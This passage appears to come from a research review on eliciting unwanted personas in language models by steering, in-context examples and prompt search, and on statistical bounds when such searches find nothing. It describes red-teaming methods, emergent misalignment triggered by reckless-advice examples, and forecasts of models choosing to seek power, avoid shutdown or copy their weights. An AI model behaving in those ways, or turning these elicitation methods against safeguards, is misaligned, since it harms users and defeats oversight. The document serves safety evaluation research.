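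They also suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen model resist steering. The steering may simply have had little effect on them, since in the first column Gemma's steered rate is almost exactly its neutral rate and the larger Qwen model's is slightly lower than its own. The researchers checked only on Llama that steering at α = 1 expressed the personas about as strongly as the prompts did. If activations are larger in the bigger models, a vector of the same length would have less effect there.

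The form of the prompt also affected the results. Adding five harmless exchanges to Gemma's persona prompts cut the unsafe rate from 31.6% to 2.8%. The examples probably reinforced safe behavior as well as the persona, because on Llama even neutral examples lowered the rate slightly, from 3.3% to 2.8%. A search that always included harmless examples would have made Gemma look much safer than it was.

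### A persona that was safe when prompted and unsafe when steered

The most striking case is a persona that Li, Yang and colleagues call the conscientious cooperator, which is high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. On Llama, it gave unsafe replies 3.7% of the time with a system prompt and 0.3% with examples. When the researchers steered the model towards the same traits, the rate was 81.8%, the highest of any persona. Steering raised the rate in all eight areas, including from 4% to 100% for requests about violence. For a careless persona, low in conscientiousness, the rate fell from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered.

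To test whether the steering was simply stronger than the prompt, the researchers varied the steering strength α from 0.25 to 2 for five personas. At the weakest setting, only 11.3% of replies were unsafe on average, but the five personas ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompts, with a correlation of −0.90. The reversal is much less clear across all 24 steered personas at α = 1, where the rank correlation is −0.37 and could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports a claim about particular personas better than a general rule that prompting and steering give opposite rankings.

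In a second control, a judge rated how strongly replies to 50 everyday prompts expressed each persona's traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. Across three personas, α = 1 came closest to the strength of the system prompts, with an average gap of 0.22. The gap was larger for the conscientious cooperator, at 0.41, but that still seems too small to explain the difference between 81.8% unsafe replies and the 3.8% in this control.

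Prompting and steering can make a persona show equally strongly in the text while producing different activations inside the model. For three personas, the two kinds of prompt produced similar activations, with cosine similarities averaging 0.83 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. In some later layers, the similarity between prompted and steered activations fell below 0.20. Steering also moved the activations three to five times further from their usual values than prompting did. At least some of these comparisons used α = 4, so they may exaggerate the distance at the strength used in the safety tests.

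Li, Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the refusal direction, a direction in activation space associated with refusing requests. On Llama, the vectors for conscientiousness and agreeableness point slightly away from it, with average cosines of −0.16 and −0.11, so adding them would also weaken refusal. The neuroticism vector points slightly towards refusal, and the highly neurotic persona was the safest under steering, at 8.7%.

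This can't be the whole explanation. Steering towards carelessness subtracts the conscientiousness vector, which should strengthen refusal, but the unsafe rate was still 29.5%, compared with 3.8% for the neutral persona. Every steered persona except the neurotic one had an unsafe rate at least that high. Much of the effect may come from disturbing the model's activations in almost any direction, and the persona may only determine its size.

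It is also doubtful that the steered model had a conscientious persona at all. When asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, it called plagiarism a vital part of academic and professional work and began a numbered list of strategies. The reply is orderly and has an eager, helpful tone, but a conscientious person would be unlikely to write it. Steering may have kept the persona's manner while removing the assistant's usual limits.

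The result extends beyond one model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the conscientious cooperator was unsafe 6.3% of the time when prompted and 51.2% of the time in a smaller test with steering at α = 1. A similar reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear reversal. On Qwen3.5-9B, the unsafe rate rose from 7.5% to 23.5% for the conscientious cooperator and from 10.0% to 44.5% for a competitive persona that is also high in conscientiousness.

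### Whether steered states matter when users can only type

Chat users can't add vectors to a model's activations, so the 81.8% figure doesn't predict what they will encounter. There may be no text that puts the model in that state, since the theorem by Dherin and colleagues converts contexts into weight changes but not weight changes into contexts.

The finding matters directly wherever people can change the model's internals, as anyone can when the weights are public. A developer might also use steering to give a product its personality and choose the conscientious and agreeable combination because it looked safest in prompt tests, but on Llama that would have been the worst choice of the 24.

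For a text-only deployment, the steered state is better treated as a behaviour to search for with prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues used one fixed system prompt per persona and never searched for better ones, so 3.7% is the rate for that prompt, not an upper limit for text. A searcher could use the steered replies as targets, and could also place them in the context as earlier assistant turns, much as Wolf and colleagues fed text from a badly behaved copy of a model to the original. If both failed, a tester would have somewhat better grounds for thinking text can't reproduce the steered behaviour.

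### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that doesn't appear in its training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The persona selection model suggests that this happens because giving bad advice that nobody asked for is evidence of a reckless or malicious character, so training on such advice makes that character more likely in general.

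If this explanation is right, a prompt containing the same examples should have a similar effect, because it provides the same evidence about the character. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported such an effect from examples in the context, without changing the weights. In these tests, the prompt ends with a harmless question, and the tester checks whether the model gives a harmful answer anyway. Many-shot jailbreaking prompts usually end with a harmful request.

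Prompts of this kind both show the model harmful text and invite it to continue writing in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the two by presenting the same harmful answers in different ways.

The researchers took examples of reckless advice on finance and extreme sports from datasets that others had made to study emergent misalignment. Each context contained eight pieces of advice. In one version, these were questions and answers, followed by a new question and a blank for the reply. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from third-party documents. The researchers drew ten separate sets of advice for each topic and asked 64 questions after each set. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment.

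On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the financial examples led to misaligned replies 30.6% of the time when they appeared as questions and answers, compared with 0.6% when they appeared as documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The question-and-answer format produced more misaligned replies for every set of advice, and the differences barely changed on a subset of 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. In one similar test, a user felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

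### What makes a model continue a bad example

Further tests showed that the question-and-answer format alone did not cause the misalignment. When Liu and colleagues labelled the exchanges as negative examples, Gemini gave no misaligned replies. When they presented the advice as a log of earlier assistant answers, 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised this rate to 52.3%, and the same instruction raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. Safe advice followed by the instruction produced no misaligned replies, so misalignment required both harmful content and some cue to continue it.

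The instruction makes these higher rates less informative about personas. A model told to keep the attitude of the reckless advice may only be role-playing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern. The 30% rate without an explicit instruction is better evidence of a persona that controls the model's behavior, although the empty reply space is also a kind of implicit prompt.

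The source of the advice mattered for some models. Liu and colleagues placed it either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini did so at similar rates in both cases, between 44.8% and 52.4%. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time for finance and 19.0% for sports when the advice was in the assistant's turns, but no more than 1.9% when it came from a tool. A searcher that could write only tool output would have found almost no misaligned replies from Grok.

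Other models were less susceptible or showed no effect. Without the instruction to continue, Grok's rates were 10.9% for financial examples and 12.5% for a set of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% with false beliefs, and with financial examples it showed almost no difference between formats. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, but each had only 32 replies per condition. With that few, a model that gave misaligned replies 5% of the time would still show none about one time in five.

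Unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, more examples didn't make the effect stronger. Gemini's rate was about 40% for two to eight examples and fell to 7.8% for 64, as the model refused more often. The decline comes from a single set of financial advice, but it is a reason to search short contexts as well as long ones.

A system message telling Gemini to treat the advice as untrusted evidence stopped the behaviour in these tests. Four combinations of topic and attack had produced misaligned replies 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. With the message, none of the 105 replies per combination was misaligned. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a searcher that could revise them might have found a way around the message.

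Some of the reported rates are probably too low because the judge missed misaligned replies. A person who checked 80 replies from the later experiments confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more. Of the 11 sampled Gemini replies to the instruction to continue, the person considered all misaligned, while the judge flagged only two.

### Where the two approaches overlap and what remains untested

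Context and training overlap most clearly in emergent misalignment, where narrow bad examples in either prompts or fine-tuning data can lead to broad misconduct. But models vary so much in their susceptibility to examples in context that a clean result from testing one method can't yet replace a test of the other. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their models on the advice they put in the prompts, so their study doesn't show whether the models that resist it in context would also resist it in training.

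Prompting and steering can also differ in what they bring out. Steering brought out unsafe replies from Llama that a prompt for the same traits rarely did. In an experiment on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, Liu and colleagues identified a direction in the activations that distinguished prompts combining harmful advice with an instruction to continue from the other conditions. The prompts alone produced misaligned replies 20.3% of the time. Pushing the activations further along the direction lowered the rate to 9.4%, and pushing them the other way had no more effect than control directions did. The prompts had brought out conduct that this form of steering couldn't strengthen, so a tester can't replace a context search with a few steering vectors.

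None of the three studies compares an adaptive context search with a small weight change on the same persona. Che and colleagues used searches that adapted to the model, but they looked for compliance with harmful requests and for knowledge. The other two studies tested behavior closer to personas, but with fixed prompts. The models most susceptible to bad examples in context, Gemini and Grok, are closed, which limits what outsiders can do to their weights. GPT-OSS-20B would suit a direct comparison, since its weights are public and prompts already affect it.

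Such an experiment would have to distinguish bringing out a persona the model already has from teaching it a new one. One way would be to count how many training steps many different personas take to appear, including some invented ones that are unlikely to be in the pre-training data. If the personas that appear after the fewest steps are also the ones that a context search finds, the number of steps would be a useful second measure of how accessible a persona is. If the search then missed a persona that also took as many steps to appear as an invented one, that would be stronger evidence that the model lacks it than the failed search alone. The measure could still fail for misconduct that depends on a specific cue in the context, because after a few training steps the misconduct might still appear only when the cue is present.

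## Statistical conclusions from a search that finds nothing

If a tester draws contexts at random from a stated distribution and finds no hits, the result still sets an upper limit on how often the persona can appear in that distribution. How tight the limit is depends on the number of independent draws and on how reliably the judge detects the persona.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model shows the unwanted persona in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that it never appears in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the persona appears in none of 2,100 conversations, the bound is about 0.14%, or one in 700. If the true rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting this result.

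Engineers have long certified devices in this way. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also considers systems whose developers have already tuned them to pass the test. Such tuning can invalidate the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each on new conversations, and every version has a true failure rate equal to the bound. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who releases that version has to test it again on new conversations before claiming 95% confidence.

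The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the model is safe. How much a clean result should change a tester's mind depends on which failure rates the tester is comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a given failure rate with half that rate. If 520 prompts produce no failures, that result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, which is fairly strong evidence. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, also calculates how many clean prompts a regulator would need if they start undecided and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator would need 915 to tell 1% from 0.5%, and 92,097 to tell 0.01% from 0.005%.

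The bound also applies only to the average rate across contexts. One model might show the persona in 0.1% of its replies to every context, while another shows it in every reply to one context in a thousand. If we sample one reply per context, we are equally likely to miss the persona in both models, but an attacker who finds one of the second model's vulnerable contexts can reuse it and succeed every time.

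A single reply is weak evidence about the context that produced it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts on single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 replies, sampled with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The verdict on a single reply matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, and the verdict on three replies matched it for 95%. The problem remains at temperature zero, where a small Gemma model still failed about 5.5% of the time in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026).

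### What counts as one draw

A sample of 2,100 conversations rarely amounts to 2,100 independent draws. Suppose the tester wrote 700 scenarios and ran three conversations in each. If one conversation in a scenario is clean, the other two are more likely to be clean. The safe approach is to count a scenario as failed if any of its conversations fails. With 700 clean scenarios, the bound is 0.43%. The failure rate per conversation can't exceed the failure rate per scenario, so this bound holds however similar the three conversations are.

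If the similarity is moderate, the tester can correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.2, so the 2,100 conversations count as 1,750 independent ones and the bound is about 0.17%. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal size. Kaur cautions that this correction is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clusters directly.

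The choice of unit can change a result considerably. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a test of an evaluation system found no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Splitting the same data by operating regime gives 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and reports the 5.4% bound only as a description.

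Some reports don't contain enough information to calculate the relevant rate. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had drawn a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Because users receive individual replies, the relevant rate is the share of replies that were harmful, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

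### Ruling out many behaviours at once

A tester may want to rule out a whole list of personas with one sample. The sampling theorem in *GenCtrl*, the control-theory study by Cheng and colleagues, gives the number of draws this takes. Let N be the number of behaviour classes and δ the accepted chance of error. If the number of independent draws m satisfies

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every class whose probability is at least p.

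The second term comes from the following argument. The chance that m draws all miss a class of probability p or more is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N classes, the chance of missing at least one such class is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With one class and δ = 0.05, it reduces to the zero-failure bound.

With N = 275, the number of roles in the persona map by Lu and colleagues, and δ = 0.05, finding every role with a probability of at least 0.001 takes about 8,600 draws. A single role would take about 3,000, so checking 275 roles instead of one less than triples the number of draws. Rarity has a much larger effect, and the same list requires about 8.6 million draws for p = 10⁻⁶.

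Cheng and colleagues describe a behaviour missing from such a sample as unreachable with confidence 1 − δ, but they treat classes with a probability below p as negligible. In a persona search, "unreachable" therefore means "rarer than p". A persona that appears in one conversation in 100,000 has a 92% chance of not appearing in 8,600 draws. In a service that handles a million such conversations a day, it would appear about ten times.

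The theorem applies to any model, including a closed one, because it assumes nothing about the model's internals. But it requires all draws to come from one fixed input distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs drawn after the tester changes the system prompt, the simulated users or the mix of topics. The draws must also be independent, and the judge must assign each reply to the right class.

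### When the judge misses failures

If the judge recognises only 70% of the replies that show the persona, a true rate of p produces flagged replies at a rate of 0.7p, and the zero-failure bound applies to the flagged rate. Dividing by 0.7 to bound the true rate raises the bound from 0.14% to 0.20% for 2,100 independent conversations, and from 0.43% to 0.61% for 700 scenarios. The number of draws in the theorem rises from 8,600 to about 12,300.

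Judges can do much worse than this. The judge in the reckless-advice experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues caught only 14 of 34 misaligned replies. That detection rate would raise the bound for 2,100 clean conversations to about 0.35%.

The correction assumes that every failure has the same chance of being missed. If the judge flags all openly hostile replies but never flags a polite persona that steers purchases towards one company, its average detection rate might still be 70%. Dividing by 0.7 would then give a reasonable bound for failures overall but no bound for the polite persona, which could appear in every conversation undetected. The tester therefore has to measure the detection rate on examples of the persona being searched for.

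### Why adaptive search breaks the calculation

An adaptive searcher usually finds more failures than random sampling does, but its attempts aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, because each message depends on earlier replies. If the searcher tries 2,000 small variations on one bad idea, the results may be hardly more informative than the first attempt alone.

Kaur argues that the independent unit in such a search is the whole campaign. To repeat it, the tester has to start again with a different random seed or operator and no shared memory. If a tester runs 21 independent campaigns of 100 messages each and none finds the persona, the upper bound on the success rate is 13% per campaign, not the 0.14% per message that comes from treating all 2,100 messages as independent. The 13% bound applies to how often the searcher succeeds within 100 messages, not to how often ordinary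 users will meet the persona.

The campaigns can still be better evidence than the random sample. Kaur measures their value by comparing how often a procedure succeeds against models that have the problem with how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns multiply the odds by only about 7.6. If the searcher succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

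To know these rates, the tester needs control models, including one known to have the persona. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur notes that they almost never report how often their procedures succeed against the controls. Results from the control can also be misleading if the target model detects the test and suppresses the persona while the control doesn't. In that case all the campaigns may fail for the same reason, and running more would not help.

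Reweighting the results can't turn an adaptive search that finds nothing into a random sample either. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a substitute distribution and weights each harm score by the same ratio of probabilities that the propensity bound uses. In principle, a tester could weight a searcher's contexts by how likely they are in ordinary use. But if no reply shows the persona, every score is zero, so the weighted average is zero whatever the weights. The tester would also need to know how likely users are to write each context, which in long conversations depends on how they respond to the model.

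### Estimating the types a search has missed

The theorem by Cheng and colleagues requires a list of classes, but testers can also estimate the total probability of types they have never seen without such a list. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how geneticists use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

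The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw shows a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 2,000 random conversations produce many kinds of failure, 40 of which appear only once, the estimate is 40/2,000, or 2%. This is the fraction of the 2,000 conversations whose type does not occur among the other 1,999, so it is also the chance that a conversation set aside at random would be new relative to the rest.

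The estimate can be far off in samples of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz (2003), which states that with probability at least 1 − γ the error after n draws is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For n = 2,000 and 95% confidence, this comes to 11.4 percentage points, so the guarantee allows any true value from 0% to about 13%. The typical error may be much smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible distribution. Reducing the guaranteed error to one percentage point would take about 257,000 conversations.

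An error of one percentage point would still be large for a persona that appears once in a million conversations. Relative error matters more there, because it shows whether the estimate is off by a factor of two or of a thousand. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator keeps the relative error small for every distribution. Good–Turing keeps it small when there are many rare types whose probabilities decline slowly, but not when the probabilities decline quickly. Testers generally don't know which of these patterns a model's personas follow.

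The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation shows a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations. If a search finds no failures, this estimate is zero, which is less informative than the zero-failure bound because it doesn't allow for failures the search missed by chance. A tester can learn more from such a search by having the judge sort every reply by persona, including the harmless ones. If 40 harmless personas appeared once each in 2,000 conversations, the estimate is that about 2% of future conversations would show a persona the search hasn't seen. Some of those personas might be unwanted, but the estimate doesn't show how many.

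Red-teamers don't appear to use the method yet. The closest application is *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which extends Good–Turing to machine-learning systems in sensing devices. It estimates the total probability of situations with no examples in the data or too few to support reliable predictions. A persona tester could similarly count personas that appeared too few times for anyone to describe how they behave.

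The estimate would be misleading for an adaptive search. If a searcher settles on one pattern of attack, as EMBER's did, and the tester classifies failures by pattern, no type appears just once and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. If a searcher is rewarded for novelty, the estimate would be too high, because the searcher avoids repeats and so increases the number of types seen once.

### Certificates for banks of persona prompts

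Some researchers combine random sampling of contexts with exact calculations for each one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the probability that a reply to a given prompt breaks a rule. It builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a fixed program checks each reply once it is complete. In the paper's toy example, after eight steps of the model, completed replies with a total probability of 58% have passed the check, 9% have failed and 33% are unresolved. The true probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 58% and 91%.

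Wadhwa and colleagues apply this to banks of adversarial system prompts built from personas. After each sentence of a persona's description, a generator inserts each of 20 or 32 additional instructions with a probability of 5%. The bank for insecure code has nine personas, the one for toxic text has ten, and the one for privacy has one. Paired with ordinary test requests, the banks contain between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts. For each task, they draw 300 prompts at random and call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of replies would break the rule.

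The table shows the smallest share of each bank that is risky, at 95% confidence.

| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

These are certificates of risk, and the method is much weaker at certifying safety. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, BEAVER classified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. The true share of risky prompts in the sample is therefore between 18% and 53%. Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky, so the upper end of their confidence interval, 22.8%, is not an upper bound on the true share.

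Safe prompts are harder to certify partly because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways. Each phrasing may be so improbable that BEAVER never resolves it, even if together they make up most of the probability. A prompt certified safe may also still produce a bad reply up to 10% of the time. If all 300 prompts were certified safe, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the bank is unsafe, but the overall failure rate could be as high as 11%. One clean reply to each of the 300 prompts would limit that rate to 1%. BEAVER's advantage is that it can prove that no tested prompt has a failure probability above 10%.

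On the toxicity task for Gemma, BEAVER certified 281 prompts as risky, while a sampling method with the same budget certified 52. The sampling method also had to prove its verdicts with certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it had drawn. Ordinary statistics would do better than that method, since 40 toxic replies out of 100 already show beyond reasonable doubt that a prompt is risky.

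BEAVER has more basic limits as a test for personas. It needs the model's token probabilities, and the experiments capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. The programs that checked the replies looked for known email addresses, insecure code patterns and toxic words. The personas were a means of getting bad output, and the test did not measure whether the model had adopted one.

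### Bounds on long conversations

If each turn of a conversation is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened in earlier turns, then a 50-turn conversation stays safe throughout with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the minimum per turn is 0.95, this lower bound is about 0.60 after ten turns and 0.08 after 50.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to slow this decay. They represent the conversation up to each turn as a point and group the points into clusters, called modes. A model may be very safe while a conversation stays within a mode and less safe when it moves to another, so they use a separate rate for each case instead of applying the worst rate to every turn. In their example, a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. If the model is safe with probability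 0.98 on each turn within a mode and 0.7 at each change, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. Using a worst-case rate of 0.9 throughout would give 0.12.

Liu, Chong and colleagues give another bound based on what they call safety persistence. They measure how far a conversation is from the unsafe region, and let β be the guaranteed probability that a turn is safe and also keeps a set fraction of that distance. The bound after k turns is βᵏ. They present this as an improvement when β is higher than the worst-case safety rate per turn, but by their own definitions β can't be higher, because every turn that counts towards β is also a safe turn. In their experiment on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, β was 0.79 and the worst-case rate was 0.78, a difference that would have to come from how they estimated the two numbers.

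The combined bounds are still low. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models tested, the certified chance of a safe conversation was 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after 20. Both models did better than this in practice under an attack that gradually escalates its requests, with 62% of GPT-4o's ten-turn conversations and 22% of LLaMA's 20-turn conversations remaining safe. But the formal guarantee covers only users whose messages differ by at most five characters from a set of reference messages. It doesn't apply to someone who rephrases a request or changes the subject, which any search for personas would do.

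The decay comes from building a guarantee one turn at a time. If the tester samples whole conversations instead, 2,100 clean ones of 50 turns each limit the failure rate per conversation to 0.14%. This requires 105,000 replies, and the limit holds only for the kind of user in the sample. Clean one-turn conversations can't establish the same limit, because replies can get worse as a conversation goes on, as Salmani and Lewis found.

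### Contexts outside the tested distribution

Every bound in this section applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Kaur illustrates this with a simple case in which failures occur only in a group of contexts that the test almost never draws but that make up nearly all of the model's actual use. The test will almost certainly find no failures, and the model will fail almost constantly after release.

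A tester can transfer the bound by assuming a link between the two distributions. For example, if no context is more than ten times as common in actual use as in the test, a bound of 0.14% in the test becomes 1.4% in use. But the assumption needs its own evidence, and existing benchmarks give some reason for doubt. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. The benchmark prompts had an average text similarity of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur adds that this comparison covers ordinary use, and that the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

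Even a perfect sample of past use would not show what attackers can bring out, because they choose their contexts. A paragraph that brings out the persona every time may be so unlikely under any distribution a tester could sample that it would not appear in billions of draws. The average failure rate can then be far below one in a million, even though an attacker who has found the paragraph can paste it into every conversation. Methods that extrapolate from observed failures to rarer ones have the same limit, because they also estimate rates within a distribution.

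## Statistical forecasts of failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on thousands of conversations before releasing it to users who start millions a day. Suppose each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of showing an unwanted persona. The chance that the persona appears at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for a test of 1,000 replies, 63% for a million replies, and 95% for three million.

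The zero-failure bound can't help with rates this low unless the test is about as large as the deployment. To estimate the rates of rarer failures, a tester has to extrapolate from smaller samples or find a way to measure small probabilities with less compute.

### Rare contexts and rare replies

A persona that appears in an average of one reply in a million may appear every time in a few rare contexts or occasionally in common ones. To tell which, a tester has to sample many replies to the same context and estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that context shows the persona.

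Models can give rare harmful replies to many harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

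Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one reply in a set of 10,000 harmless ones about 63% of the time. A judge accurate enough for an ordinary test can therefore make too many errors to measure rare failures.

### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of contexts to forecast how dangerous the worst contexts will be in a much larger deployment. The tester draws contexts at random from the distribution expected in deployment and estimates the probability p that each one elicits the behaviour. These estimates are informative even when every p is small, because a context with p = 10⁻³ is closer to failure than one with p = 10⁻⁹.

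The next step converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at one in a million to 0.37 at 50%. The tester then ranks the scores. In a sample of 1,000 contexts, the highest score marks roughly the level that one context in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest the level that one in 500 exceeds, and so on. If S(ψ) is the fraction of contexts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

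ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Setting S to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one context in n should exceed. The tester then converts this score back into a probability.

For example, suppose one context in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The score rises by 0.29 between these two points, and the line adds the same amount for every further tenfold increase in the number of contexts. Each step multiplies the probability's exponent by three quarters, so it goes from −8 to −6, −4.5, −3.4 and −2.5. The forecast for the worst of a million contexts is therefore about 0.3%, about 3,000 times the 10⁻⁶ that one context in 1,000 exceeded.

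The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is nearly linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with the power laws that describe how models improve with training, but don't prove that elicitation scores must behave this way.

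The extended line yields forecasts of three quantities. One is the highest elicitation probability among n contexts, and another is the share of contexts above a chosen threshold. Both describe contexts that bring out the behaviour especially often. The third, aggregate risk, is the chance that at least one of n contexts produces the behaviour when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

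Aggregate risk can be high even if every individual probability is low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they calculated the probability that the target model would answer each query with one fixed harmful sentence. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries and covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

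The second experiment was closer to a persona search. It used 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy its weights or other important information elsewhere.

The researchers compared their method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

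| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

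An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Larger samples made the forecasts more accurate. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and in forecasts of the highest probability of harmful information, the log-normal method was too low 72% of the time and the new method 34%.

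These errors are hard to translate into practical terms. The probability of one exact sentence is often minuscule, and the plots extend down to 10⁻⁴⁰, where a factor of 50 makes no practical difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The average error was only 0.17, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%. The error was smaller partly because the probabilities were larger, and a value between 10% and 100% leaves little room for an error measured in powers of ten.

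When Jones and colleagues scored each system prompt on ten questions together instead of one, the two methods had similar errors. This result is the most relevant to personas, because a persona has to appear across questions. The advantage of fitting only the highest scores may therefore not carry over to personas.

The tests also extended over at most three orders of magnitude, for example from a thousand queries to a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking such a forecast would take billions of measurements.

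The forecasts can also help a tester choose which model to search with. In one experiment, a fixed budget could buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. Using the forecasts to choose identified the option that found the higher elicitation probability 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

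### Importance sampling for a single context

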